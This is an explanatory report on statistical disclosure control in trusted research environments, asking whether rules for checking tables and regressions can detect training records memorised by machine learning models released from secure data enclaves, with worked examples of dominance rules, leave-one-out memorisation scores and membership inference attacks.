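# Can output-checking rules for tables detect memorised records in machine learning models trained on confidential data?

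## What is checked before results leave a secure data enclave, and why models are a new case

A trusted research environment (TRE), also called a secure data environment, safe haven or enclave, is a secure computing facility where approved researchers analyse confidential data and from which nothing leaves unchecked. Researchers usually log in to a remote desktop and analyse the records their project needs there, without names or other direct identifiers. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case. A researcher sees the age, medication and hospital admissions of each of 5,000 people, and may publish the finding that those over 60 who take a particular drug go into hospital with heart problems less often, but the 5,000 rows stay in the TRE.

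Universities, government agencies, charities and companies run such facilities. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, surveyed the field for its *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025*, and 48 of the 63 organisations that replied described themselves as TREs.

Many TREs organise their safeguards using the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics and other data providers developed in the 2010s. The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* summarises the five: data owners approve each project as being for the public good (safe projects), researchers have training and authorisation (safe people), the facility prevents unauthorised use (safe settings), the provider treats the data to protect confidentiality (safe data), and staff screen whatever comes out (safe outputs). A request to take out a machine learning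 model falls under safe outputs.

### The path of a result

An output is anything a researcher wants to take out of the TRE, such as a table, a graph, a set of regression results or sometimes a whole paper. Output checking is the review of each output for disclosure risk before it leaves. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process in *Setting up output checking processes*. The researcher produces the result, perhaps removes anything that looks risky, puts the file in an agreed place and notifies the checking team. A checker assesses it and either approves it or sends it back. Green, Kendal and colleagues recommend that a second checker then review whatever the first approved. Some data owners also insist on seeing results before release, which adds delays that the TRE does not control. The Honest Broker Service for health and social care data in Northern Ireland allows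 up to 20 working days to clear final outputs and five for a conference abstract (HBS, 2026).

Checkers assume that researchers are honest. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), a manual for researchers and checkers, gives two reasons. A checker probably could not detect a deliberately falsified result, and vetting should have kept out anyone who would submit one. The assumption carries very little risk for a one-page table.

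### What counts as disclosure

Statistical disclosure control (SDC) refers to methods that reduce the risk of published results revealing information about an identifiable person or firm. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) says a disclosure happens when someone recognises or learns, through released data, something they did not already know about another person or organisation. The Government Analysis Function accepts that no method removes this risk entirely, and asks that it be acceptably low while the data remain useful.

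Disclosure often happens in two steps. A reader works out whom a figure refers to (identity disclosure), then learns something new about that person (attribute disclosure). *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical table that shows a single female accountant from Cornwall among the deaths from a new Covid variant. Anyone who knew such a woman, and knew that she had died, could identify her and learn the cause of her death.

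Class disclosure occurs when a result shows that all or none of a group share a trait, which reveals something about every member without singling anyone out. If a report states that all the students in a survey had taken cannabis, a reader who knows that a particular student took part learns something about that student, however large the survey was. Whether this matters depends on context. Ritchie contrasts this with a table showing that no patient over 80 has a living parent, where nobody learns anything from the zero cell.

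### Rules and principles

Checkers start from rules of thumb, the most familiar of which sets a minimum number of people behind every published figure. Trusted research environments (TREs) differ in how they apply these rules. Under rules-based checking, the rules are hard limits, so a TRE will not release a table with too few people in one cell, even if the table is harmless.

Under principles-based checking, the same rule is a guide, and the checker can depart from it. A researcher may ask for an exception, for which Ritchie sets three conditions: the output must be non-disclosive, the detail must matter to the research, and the researcher must not make a habit of asking. The checker can also refuse a table that satisfies every rule, for instance because the patients in it are unusually easy to recognise. A principles-based TRE can therefore set stricter rules than a rules-based one, because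 it can still make justified exceptions. Green and colleagues report that most British TREs are principles-based, and that those describing themselves as rules-based make informal exceptions anyway.

Both approaches rely on a person who can look at an output and imagine what might go wrong. Ritchie recommends assuming that the output is harmless, then trying to construct a specific chain of events that would end in a breach, and asking whether it is plausible. Both approaches also rely on most requests being routine. In Ritchie's breakdown, 90 per cent of requests are standard and need no special skill, 9 per cent need some judgement, and 1 per cent are new enough that somebody has to work out a rule for them. Ritchie adds that no type of output should be in this last group twice, but trained models have been in it for several years.

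### What a trained model file contains

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and test results, into a prediction, such as the chance that the patient will be back in hospital within a month. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a training program sets so that the predictions fit a set of records with known outcomes (the training data). In logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, the parameters are the weights on each input. In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, they are the variable and cut-off used in each question. In a neural network, they are the weights on the connections between many simple units, and a network can have millions or even billions of these weights.

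Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) note in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* that a saved model may also hold its architecture, meaning the layout of a neural network. It may also hold the settings the researcher chose, sometimes with the names of the variables. Many neural network files record the state of training when it stopped, so that someone can resume it later.

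Some types of model contain actual records. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction for a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in the training data, so the model file must contain those patients' records. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, keeps the training records that determine the boundary. Many researchers do not know this, and Ritchie and colleagues warn that checkers cannot always tell which numbers in such a file are parameters and which are data.

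A model file that contains rows of data is the easier problem, at least in principle, because anyone who knows the model type knows the rows are there, and TREs already have a policy on rows. The harder problem is a file that contains only parameters but still retains information about particular people.

### Learning and memorising

In an invented example, a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days. One training record is that of a woman of 34 with a rare metabolic disorder and a broken hip, who came back after nine days. Hardly anyone else in the data resembles her. A model trained on all the other records would put her risk at 15 per cent, but the model trained with her record puts it at 90 per cent. Changing only her age, to 35, lowers the prediction to 20 per cent. The same model predicts 60 per cent for a man of 80 with heart failure, and would do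 so with or without his record in the training data, because the records of thousands of similar patients support the same prediction.

The model has learned something about heart failure, but it has also learned that one patient with exactly this woman's details was readmitted. Memorisation is a model's dependence on a particular training record beyond what it would have learned from the other records. In her case, it is the difference between 15 and 90. A colleague who knows her age and diagnoses could enter them, notice the odd spike, and conclude that she was in the data and was readmitted. If the hospital had trained the model only on patients of an addiction clinic, her presence in the data would itself disclose that she had been a patient there.

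A membership inference attack is a systematic version of what the colleague did. It tests whether one can tell from a model that a given record was in its training data. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues note that models are often more confident about records they were trained on than about other records, and these attacks exploit that difference.

Memorisation is related to overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data so closely that it does much worse on new cases. Developers routinely check for overfitting by holding back some records and comparing the model's scores on those with its scores on the training data. These scores are averages, so they can miss the memorisation of single records. A model can predict well for new patients and still have memorised a few unusual ones from its training data. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues point to research on GPT-2,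 an early large language model, that found memorised sensitive data even without overfitting. A good score on held-back records is therefore only weak evidence that a model protects privacy.

### Why not treat a model as a large regression?

TREs release regression coefficients with hardly any checks. A neural network is, loosely speaking, a regression with a great many coefficients, and Ritchie and colleagues take this comparison seriously. Each coefficient summarises all the records. Adding one person shifts every coefficient, so nobody can recover that person's data by subtracting one set of results from another. At first sight, the same is true of a machine learning model.

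They argue against the comparison on grounds of scale and purpose. A very large statistical model might have a hundred or so coefficients, and the statistician wants to know whether tall people are better at basketball than short people. The developer of a machine learning model wants to predict how good a particular person will be, and may use millions of parameters to do so. That leaves far more room for an unusual individual's data to affect the model. It also means that checkers can't use their ordinary method, because nobody can read a million numbers in a binary file and imagine a chain of events that could lead to disclosure.

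Ritchie and colleagues are less certain about what follows. Even a model with very many parameters will seldom reproduce anybody's record exactly, and SDC has never settled whether getting several facts about one person approximately right counts as disclosure. Their two groups of readers also worry about different things. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attacker would be right, while TRE staff and data owners do not want anyone even to believe they have found a person in the results, because a mistaken belief also damages public trust. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) places trained models on a range from plain aggregates to copies of the original records, according to how much individual detail each model retains. On that view, there is no general answer to whether models are safe, and the checker has to find out where on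 the range each model falls. That judgement also has to remain valid after release, because the TRE cannot recall a model file once other people have copies.

The assumption that researchers are honest also looks weaker for models. A large binary file has room to hide a thousand patient records, unlike a table, and Ritchie and colleagues treat deliberate hiding as a real threat for models, although they dismiss it for tables. Memorisation is a separate problem because it can happen without bad intent.

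### Why researchers ask, and how ready TREs were

A clinic cannot use a model that recognises early cancers while the model is inside a TRE. According to Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, the main reason for releasing models is to put them to use. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) gives another reason, which is that other scientists cannot reproduce the results if the model cannot leave.

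Kavianpour and colleagues published interviews with TRE operators in 2022, conducted when such requests were still new. The team approached 73 operators, and 22 agreed to take part, most of them in the United Kingdom. All 22 released tables and graphs, subject to a minimum number of people. Five allowed models to be exported, eight prohibited it and five were prepared to consider it in future. Nine said that checking algorithms, software and scripts was very challenging. Somebody could hide records in a model's weights, and an overtrained model could carry records out without anyone intending it. None of the 22 believed that software could yet replace a human checker. With so few participants, and more than two-thirds of the operators missing, the results are a poor estimate of practice across TREs in general, but they do show that organisations with nearly identical practice on tables had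 no shared practice on models.

UK LLC, whose trusted research environment holds data from long-running British population studies, does not let researchers take any AI model out, under a policy last modified in May 2026 and kept under review. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) propose instead sorting projects into tiers, by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a leak, and testing models before release. Any such scheme has to deal with models whose safety is unclear. Green and colleagues say that specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe and which are definitely unsafe, but that most models probably belong to neither group.

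TRE staff can attack a model in that middle ground themselves to see what it reveals, but this takes expertise and a lot of computing. Preen and Smith note that one leading attack typically requires training 50 to 100 additional models for comparison. They therefore begin with the rules that checkers already know. A decision tree divides patients into groups much as a table does, so checkers can count the people in each group. They can also compare the number of parameters with the number of records, and look for predictions of complete certainty, which resemble class disclosure. These structural checks are table-style rules computed from a trained model and its training data, without running an attack. A TRE is well placed to run them because it holds the data and, once the researcher makes a request, the model too.

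Preen and Smith qualify their proposal by warning that having grounds to refuse a model is different from being able to call it safe. A check might catch many dangerous models and still miss others, or it might stop many harmless ones. The question is therefore whether a checker who has the model file and the training data can use rules like those that work for tables to distinguish a model that has memorised records from one that has not.

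## The rules for tables and regressions, with worked numbers

A frequency table counts people or firms, and a magnitude table adds up their income or turnover, for example. In an invented magnitude table, one cell shows the total turnover, in thousands of pounds, of the twelve firms in one industry and region. One firm turned over 600, another 250, and the remaining ten 5 each, so the total is 900. This cell passes some of a checker's tests and fails others.

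ACRO, a free tool for researchers who work in Python, R or Stata, can run many of these tests. The researcher types "acro" in front of an ordinary command for a table or a regression, and the tool runs the command, applies the checks and prints the reasons for any failure beside the result. *SACRO* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2023) lists the default settings: at least 10 contributors per cell, at least 10 residual degrees of freedom for a regression, n = 2 and k = 0.9 for one dominance test, and p = 0.1 for the other. Version 0.4.8 of ACRO prints the same five values when it starts, and each TRE can change them in a settings file. According to the web guide *Quantitative Data*, all the secure facilities for social science in the UK plan to adopt SACRO, the larger package that contains ACRO.

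### The minimum cell count

Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs*, explain the minimum count with an example of two rival companies that make up a sector with a published turnover of £1,000,000. Company A subtracts its own turnover of £400,000 and learns that Company B's is £600,000. If a third company joins and the total becomes £1,200,000, Company A learns only that B and C have a combined turnover of £800,000. Three is therefore the smallest count at which no single contributor can work out another's figure exactly.

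The argument assumes that contributors keep their figures to themselves. If B and C shared theirs, they could work out A's turnover by the same subtraction. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, allow for this by setting the minimum at two more than the number of contributors who might pool their data. They doubt that a minimum above three normally makes sense, because an agency can seldom know how many contributors to assume would do so. In their example, 99 of the 100 firms in a cell are listed on the stock market and have to publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those figures from the total to get the last firm's, so the minimum would have to be 101 to prevent this.

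A checker also has to count related contributors as one. In the SACRO guide, Ritchie gives the examples of four doctors' surgeries under one commissioning group and five census respondents from one family. In business data, the checker should likewise combine the figures for branches of one company before applying any test. If the twelve firms in the invented cell are independent of each other, the cell passes ACRO's minimum of 10.

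### Differencing between two releases

Most TREs set the minimum above three, mainly because of differencing. Differencing means subtracting one released figure from another that covers almost the same people, which leaves a figure for the few people who are in only one of them.

Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, compares two small tables. The first counts residents by age and by urban or rural location, and has 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54. The second counts only homeowners, and has 11 in the same cell. Both cells pass a minimum of 10, but together they show that one rural resident in that age group does not own a home. For this pair of tables, a minimum of 35 would have been needed to hide every difference of one or two people.

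Averages are open to the same attack if the reader knows how many people each one covers. In an example from the SACRO guide, the 16 residents of a village earn £49,125 on average. The researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a second average of £32,400 for the other 15. Sixteen times the first average minus fifteen times the second is £300,000, which is the missing resident's income. Similarly, if the largest of the twelve firms were the only foreign-owned one, a researcher who released the total of 900 and a total of 300 for domestic firms would have revealed that firm's turnover of 600.

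A single table can be enough for differencing if it includes totals. Hundepool and colleagues describe a sector with production of 56,600 and three subsectors, one of which the agency has blanked out as too risky. The other two show 47,600 and 8,002, so the missing figure must be 998. The usual remedy is secondary suppression, which means blanking out a safe cell as well to prevent the subtraction. Even then, a reader can often put limits on the missing numbers. Suppose a table of counts has four blank cells in two rows and two columns, and the blanks add up to 7 and 3 across the rows and 6 and 4 down the columns. The top left cell can't be more than 6, because its column adds up to 6. The cell below it can't be more than 3, because its row adds up to 3, so the top left cell must be at least 3. Statistical agencies use linear programming to find such limits in larger tables.

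No defence against differencing is complete. Ritchie points out in the threshold study that proving nobody could difference a table would require knowing every other table that anyone has made or will make from the same data. A statistical agency can plan its publications together, whereas researchers in a TRE produce tables as their projects need them. Smith and colleagues report that ACRO did not compare outputs with each other in 2023, partly because organisations often lack clear rules for doing so. Nobody knows how often published research can be differenced in practice. Ritchie knows of attempts to find real cases in the literature, but they failed.

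### Where the number 10 comes from

In 2003, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, the secure research facility of the Office for National Statistics, raised its minimum from 3 to 10. According to Ritchie, the team had run simulations, since lost, which suggested that differencing became very unlikely once the minimum was above five or six. The team also thought that a higher number would cover most cases in which several records belonged to one business. It chose 10 specifically because one researcher already used it as a personal rule and a straw poll suggested that other users would accept it. Other facilities then copied the number, though minimums in secure facilities across the British public sector range from 3 to 30.

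Ritchie's study tried to supply the missing evidence by simulating pairs of tables like the ones for residents and homeowners, with different numbers of records and different proportions in each category. It blanked out every cell below the minimum and counted the cells a reader could still recover by subtraction. The results depend on whether a failure means recovering a cell with only one or two people in it, or any cell below the TRE's own minimum.

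| Records | Minimum count | Runs exposing no cell of 1 or 2 | Runs exposing no cell below the minimum | Runs with no cell blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 5% | 5% | 49% |
| 500 | 10 | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| 500 | 30 | 52% | 1% | none |
| 5,000 | 3 | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65% | 31% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 30 | 78% | 20% | 67% |

With 500 records, raising the minimum from 3 to 10 prevents many exposures of one or two people but leaves hardly any table intact. With 5,000 records, the same change does almost no damage to the tables and prevents almost no such exposures. The second measure gets worse as the minimum rises, partly because of how it is defined, since a recovered cell of eight people counts as a failure under a minimum of 10 but is acceptable under a minimum of 3.

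Simulations also produce odd combinations that real data may not contain. Ritchie repeated the exercise on three real datasets, with 686, 4,859 and 19,032 records, and neither subtracting a subset nor comparing row totals exposed any cell of one or two people. Working out unpublished cells from the published counts and percentages did expose some. If a table shows 12 rural residents in an age group, 92 per cent of them white, then 11 are white and one is not. A checker who looks only at the 12 will miss this. In the dataset of 4,859 records, 13 per cent of the implied cells contained one or two people. Ritchie suggests that better guidance, or software that makes researchers show every category, might reduce this problem more than a higher minimum would.

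Ritchie found no evidence that a minimum of 10 manages risk better or worse than other numbers. It gives some margin over three and is easy to remember. A TRE may also choose a high minimum to show that it takes a dataset seriously.

### Zeros, full cells and extremes

No minimum count protects against class disclosure. The SACRO guide has a table of education against income in which 20 people have no qualifications. Eight of them are in the lowest quarter of incomes, twelve in the next quarter, and none in the upper half. Anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the data and has no qualifications can tell from the table that the neighbour's income is below the median.

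Another table from the guide shows all 1,366 sixteen-year-olds earning at least the minimum wage, but this full cell is harmless. The data are from 2002, when there was no minimum wage for people under 18, so nobody could have been paid less than it. Ritchie calls a zero structural if the definitions force it, and evidential if it could be otherwise but surprises nobody, such as a count of zero 16-year-olds with degrees. A checker can ignore both. A count of one where everyone expects zero needs more care, because the person may be identifiable from news coverage, as a child who graduated from Oxford might be. ACRO cannot judge what people expect, and by default it treats zeros as disclosive.

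Maxima and minima are class disclosures too. Suppose a researcher reports that the 132 men in a dataset earn between £7.60 and £59.93 an hour. The higher figure is probably one man's wage. Anyone who knows that a particular man is in the data also learns that he earns no more than this. The lower figure reveals nothing about individuals, because it was the legal minimum wage for adults. The importance of the upper limit depends on the group, since £59.93 an hour is about £120,000 a year, which might be revealing about a teacher but hardly about a senior lawyer. ACRO applies the same rule to every group and rejects maxima and minima for any subgroup in a table, though a human checker can grant an exception. For the twelve firms, the maximum is the largest firm's turnover.

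Medians and other percentiles carry less risk, because a reader has to know where someone ranks before learning anything from them. The checker counts the people on each side of the percentile. If the minimum is 10, a checker would normally release the 90th percentile of pay for 132 men, because the best-paid tenth contains 13 people, but withhold it for 80 women, because their best-paid tenth contains only eight.

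### Dominance: the (n,k) rule and the p% rule

The twelve-firm cell has enough contributors and no revealing zero, but publishing it would still allow a good estimate of the largest firm's turnover. Dominance tests are meant for cells like this. Under the (n,k) rule, a checker blocks a cell if its n largest contributions add up to more than k per cent of the total. ACRO's defaults set n to 2 and k to 90. The two largest contributions here add up to 850 out of 900, or 94 per cent, so the cell fails.

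The p% rule is based on how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's turnover. The second-largest firm can subtract its own turnover of 250 from the published total of 900, which leaves 650. Since turnover cannot be negative, no other firm can have turned over more than that. If the firm knows that it has one big rival and that the others are tiny, it will estimate the rival's turnover at 650. The true figure is 600, so the estimate is about 8 per cent too high. The difference of 50 is the combined turnover of the ten small firms.

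Write X for the total, x₁ for the largest contribution and x₂ for the second largest. The second firm's estimate is X − x₂, and its error is X − x₂ − x₁, which is everything the other contributors add. The rule blocks the cell if that error is less than p per cent of the largest contribution:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

ACRO's default of p = 0.1 means 10 per cent, so the cell fails this test as well.

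| Test | ACRO default | Twelve-firm cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | 10 | 12 firms | Pass |
| (n,k) rule | Two largest hold at most 90% | 94% | Fail |
| p% rule | Remainder at least 10% of the largest | 8% | Fail |

The rule considers the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest because, as Hundepool and colleagues state, every other estimate that a single contributor can make by subtracting its own turnover from the total has a larger relative error. One of the small firms could subtract only its own 5, leaving an estimate for the largest firm of 895, which is 49 per cent too high. The largest firm could estimate the second-largest at no more than 300, which is 20 per cent too high. A firm that already had a rough idea of its small competitors' turnover could make a closer estimate, and Hundepool and colleagues describe an extended version of the rule for that situation.

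This reasoning also shows why testing only the largest contributor is not enough. In one of Hundepool and colleagues' examples, a cell total of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000 from two firms. The largest contribution is 50 per cent of the total, far below 90 per cent. Yet the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and estimate the first firm's contribution at 51,000, which is only 2 per cent too high.

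In *SACRO*, Smith and colleagues describe the p% rule as comparing the sum of the smallest N − 3 contributions with the largest, where N is the number of contributors. This leaves out the three largest, whereas the usual form leaves out two. The usual form appears in Hundepool and colleagues, the SACRO guide, and Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, the guidance of Ireland's statistics office. The twelve-firm cell fails under either version, but if one of the small firms had turned over 55 instead of 5, the usual remainder would be 100, or 17 per cent of the largest contribution, and the cell would pass. The N − 3 version would leave 45, or 7.5 per cent, and block it. Hundepool and colleagues also give a formula that leaves out three, for the case where two firms pool their figures to expose the largest. Smith and colleagues mention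 no such pooling, so the total minus the two largest is the form to use.

#### Choosing between the two tests

With n = 2, both rules use the same estimation error, but the (n,k) rule compares it with the total and the p% rule compares it with the largest contribution. Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule because it measures how close the estimate comes to the exposed firm's true contribution. In their example, a cell totals 110,000 and its two largest contributions are 52,000 and 50,000. The second firm can subtract its own contribution from the total and estimate the first firm's at 60,000, which is 15 per cent too high and so acceptable at p = 10. But the two firms hold 93 per cent of the total, so the (n,k) rule would block the cell.

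At ACRO's default settings, the p% test therefore adds nothing, at least in its usual form. If the remainder is less than 10 per cent of the largest contribution, it is also less than 10 per cent of the total, so the cell also fails the (n,k) test. A TRE that agreed with Hundepool and colleagues would have to relax the (n,k) setting for the p% test to affect any result.

They also require agencies to keep the dominance settings secret, and the cell with the firm of 55 shows why. The second firm can subtract its own turnover of 250 from the cell's total of 950 and estimate the largest firm's at 700, which is 17 per cent too high. If it also knows that the TRE blocks any cell where two firms hold more than 90 per cent, it can work out that the top two have at most 855 between them, because the TRE released the cell. The largest therefore has at most 605, and its true turnover is 600. ACRO's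 defaults are public, so a TRE that leaves them unchanged allows this inference.

It is less clear how much dominance matters in practice. Ritchie thinks it rarely has any effect on research outputs. The second-largest firm has to know that it is second and roughly how small the rest are. In an industry with two very large firms, such as British oil, each probably knows far more about the other than it could get from a published total. But a dominated cell looks like any other. The twelve firms' average turnover of 75 doesn't show that one of them turned over 600. If the researcher has not supplied the figures for a proper test, the SACRO guide tells checkers to ask whether there are few observations and whether some are several orders of magnitude larger than others.

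### Regressions and residual degrees of freedom

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as turnover, varies with other characteristics, such as the number of employees, and reports a coefficient for each characteristic. The main check is on residual degrees of freedom, the number of records minus the number of fitted parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its intercept and its slope. A line fitted to the twelve firms has 12 − 2 = 10 residual degrees of freedom, which is ACRO's minimum.

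With only two firms, the line would pass through both. Anyone who knew how many people either firm employed could put that number into the equation and calculate its turnover. A regression on more records can also fit exactly if it has as many parameters as records. The minimum keeps the number of parameters well below the number of records. Ritchie notes that even an exact fit exposes an outcome only to someone who already has all the other information about the record.

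A regression can also give the same information as a table of averages. If a researcher explains wages by whether someone is male, whether someone is white, and the combination of the two, adding the coefficients that apply to each of the four groups gives that group's average wage. Statisticians call this a saturated regression. Ritchie put one in an exam for output checkers, and the vast majority of candidates failed to notice it. Checkers should treat such a regression as a table of averages and ask for the number of people in each group, which regression output does not normally show. Under the SACRO guide, checkers should reject a regression with a single yes-or-no explanatory variable and ask for a table instead.

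Apart from these two checks, the SACRO guide classes regression coefficients as safe, meaning that a TRE can release them however sensitive the data are. The main reason is that differencing does not work on coefficients, since each one is calculated from all the records. There are exceptions, such as a category with a single member whose record alone determines a coefficient, but exploiting one requires detailed knowledge of that person. A researcher who can already see the data also has little reason to design a regression that leaks them. Ritchie writes that a genuine researcher would fail both checks only through extraordinary incompetence and effort.

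This is an argument about likelihood, and Ritchie says that the method of classification is subjective and cannot prove a statistic harmless. In 2006 Ritchie recommended hiding one of the coefficients before release, but no longer considers that necessary.

### Statbarns

Researchers use too many kinds of statistics for each to have its own rule, so the SACRO project sorted them into groups called statbarns. The name is short for "statistical barns", after a farmer who keeps cows in one building and chickens in another. Statistics in the same statbarn have a similar mathematical form, the same risks and the same remedies, even if researchers use them for different purposes. A pie chart belongs with frequency tables because it shows counts, and means belong with totals because a reader who knows the number of people can calculate one from the other.

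| Statbarn | Examples | Class | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Counts, histograms, pie charts | Unsafe | Minimum count, zeros and full cells, differencing |
| Linear aggregations | Totals, means | Unsafe | Minimum count, dominance, differencing |
| End points | Maxima, minima | Unsafe | Refuse unless there is a case for an exception |
| Position | Medians, percentiles | Unsafe, low risk | Minimum count on each side |
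| Correlation coefficients | Regression coefficients, correlations | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom, saturation |
| Shape | Standard deviation, skewness | Safe | Number of records, standard deviation of zero |

"Unsafe" means that a checker has to look at the output before release, and most unsafe outputs turn out to be releasable. The classification depends on what else a paper is likely to contain. An odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups, discloses nothing by itself. It is classed as unsafe because papers usually also report the size of each group, and a reader can often combine these sizes with the ratio to rebuild the underlying table of counts.

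The SACRO guide listed 14 statbarns in October 2023, none of them for trained machine learning models. By July 2025, the project had fully described 12 of the 14, according to *Quantitative Data*. The guide lists the risks of the other two, linked tables and cluster analysis, as unknown.

### What the rules rely on

All the table rules start from a list of contributors. Someone with access to the data can list the twelve firms in the cell and how much each contributed. Without that list, nobody could count the firms or find the largest two. ACRO therefore runs its checks when the researcher produces the table, while the records are still available.

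The dominance tests also need contributions that add up. The total of 900 is the sum of twelve amounts, so a checker can do the same subtraction as a rival firm and know precisely how close the rival would get to the largest firm's figure. Negative amounts weaken the tests because, if the cell showed profits and some of the small firms had made losses, the largest firm's figure could exceed 650. Hundepool and colleagues recommend a lower p for such data, or even going back to a minimum count. For regression coefficients, where contributions do not simply add up, the SACRO guide relies on an argument about the whole type of statistic instead of a calculation for each contributor.

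Finally, there have to be few enough figures for someone to read. A checker can see at once that a table of shares for English, Scottish, Welsh, Northern Irish and other residents covers every category, and that "73 per cent English" on its own leaves out 27 per cent. The work grows quickly when the checker also has to consider differencing, because ten released tables make 45 pairs to compare and a thousand make almost half a million.

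## How memorisation of a record is defined and measured

A checker can calculate one firm's share of a published total by dividing the firm's value by the total. A trained model is not a sum of contributions, so researchers need an experiment to measure how much it depends on one patient's record. They can train the model with and without the record and compare the predictions (the leave-one-out score), try to tell from the finished model whether the record was in the training data (membership inference), or try to recover the record's contents (extraction). A structural check is useful only if its results agree with at least one of these measures.

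### The leave-one-out score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition of memorising a label, meaning the outcome that the model should predict. For a training method A, a dataset S, and a record i with inputs xᵢ and outcome yᵢ, the score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h from A(S)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h from A(S without i)]

Here h is a trained model, and each term is the probability that h predicts the record's outcome correctly. These are probabilities because training usually involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights, so two runs on the same data give different models.

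Suppose the hospital trains its model 100 times on all the records, and 96 of the models correctly predict the readmission of the 34-year-old woman with the rare metabolic disorder. It then removes her record and trains another 100 models, 12 of which predict her readmission. Her score is 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84. For the 80-year-old man with heart failure, the counts might be 97 with his record and 96 without it, which gives a score of 0.01. Feldman treats a label as memorised if its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

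The score counts only right and wrong predictions, so it misses some leaks. Suppose adding a record to the training data raises the model's confidence in the right answer from 55 to 99 per cent. The score is zero because the prediction is correct both times, but an attacker could still notice the unusually high confidence.

Feldman also shows that the average score over all records equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new cases, the usual measure of overfitting. With 10,000 records, a gap of one percentage point could mean that every record scores 0.01, or that 100 records are completely memorised and the other 9,900 not at all.

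Calculating the score exactly is impractical for large datasets, because each record needs its own set of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that 50,000 records would need millions of runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. Each record is missing from the training data of about 30 per cent of the models, so the same models provide both halves of the comparison for every record. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of the training images scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled images. They also tried a shortcut, retraining only the last layer of the network, but it failed completely to detect memorised images.

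### Membership inference and extraction

A TRE can calculate leave-one-out scores because it has the data and can retrain the model, but an outsider has only the released model and what they already know about a person. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a new one from the same population. The attacker sees the record, including its outcome, queries the model and guesses where the record came from. If the model reveals nothing, the attacker will be right half the time.

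The simplest attack is to guess that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, 2017). Carlini and colleagues tried this on a model trained on half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The guesses were right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time for the 1 per cent of images with the lowest error, where the attacker should be surest. Easy images have a low error whether or not the model was trained on them. With hospital data, the attack would likewise pick out the patients whose records are easiest to predict, even if the model was not trained on them.

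Extraction is harder because the attacker starts without the record. For example, an attacker would have extracted a patient's record if they got a model to reveal that a 34-year-old woman with this disorder was readmitted after nine days, without knowing beforehand that any such patient existed. Researchers have mostly demonstrated extraction on models that generate text. Attribute inference is easier because the attacker already knows most of a record and uses the model to work out the rest. Yeom and colleagues proved that any advantage in attribute inference can be turned into an advantage in membership inference, but they knew of no similar result in the other direction.

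Preen and Smith use membership inference to assess models leaving a TRE. Many other attacks are harder to carry out, so resistance to membership inference is a sensible first requirement. The test also applies to any model that makes predictions, even one that cannot generate anything resembling a record.

### The likelihood ratio attack

The low-error attack fails because it applies one threshold to everybody. Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to compare each record with its own baseline. It has five steps:

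1. Train many comparison models, usually known as shadow models, in the same way as the released model. Each uses a random half of a pool of similar records, so any given record is in the training data of about half the models.
2. Choose a record and find out how confident each comparison model is in its true outcome.
3. Convert each confidence p to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
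4. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
5. Convert the released model's confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the comparison models typically predict a 15 per cent chance of readmission for the woman when trained without her record and 90 per cent when trained with it. After conversion, the means of the two curves are −1.7 and 2.2, and suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The released model predicts 90 per cent, which converts to 2.2. That is the peak of the "with" curve and 3.9 standard deviations above the mean of the "without" curve. The ratio is about 2,000, so the released model's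 confidence is far more typical of models trained on her record than of models trained without it. For the man of 80, the two curves are practically identical, so the ratio is close to 1 whatever the released model predicts.

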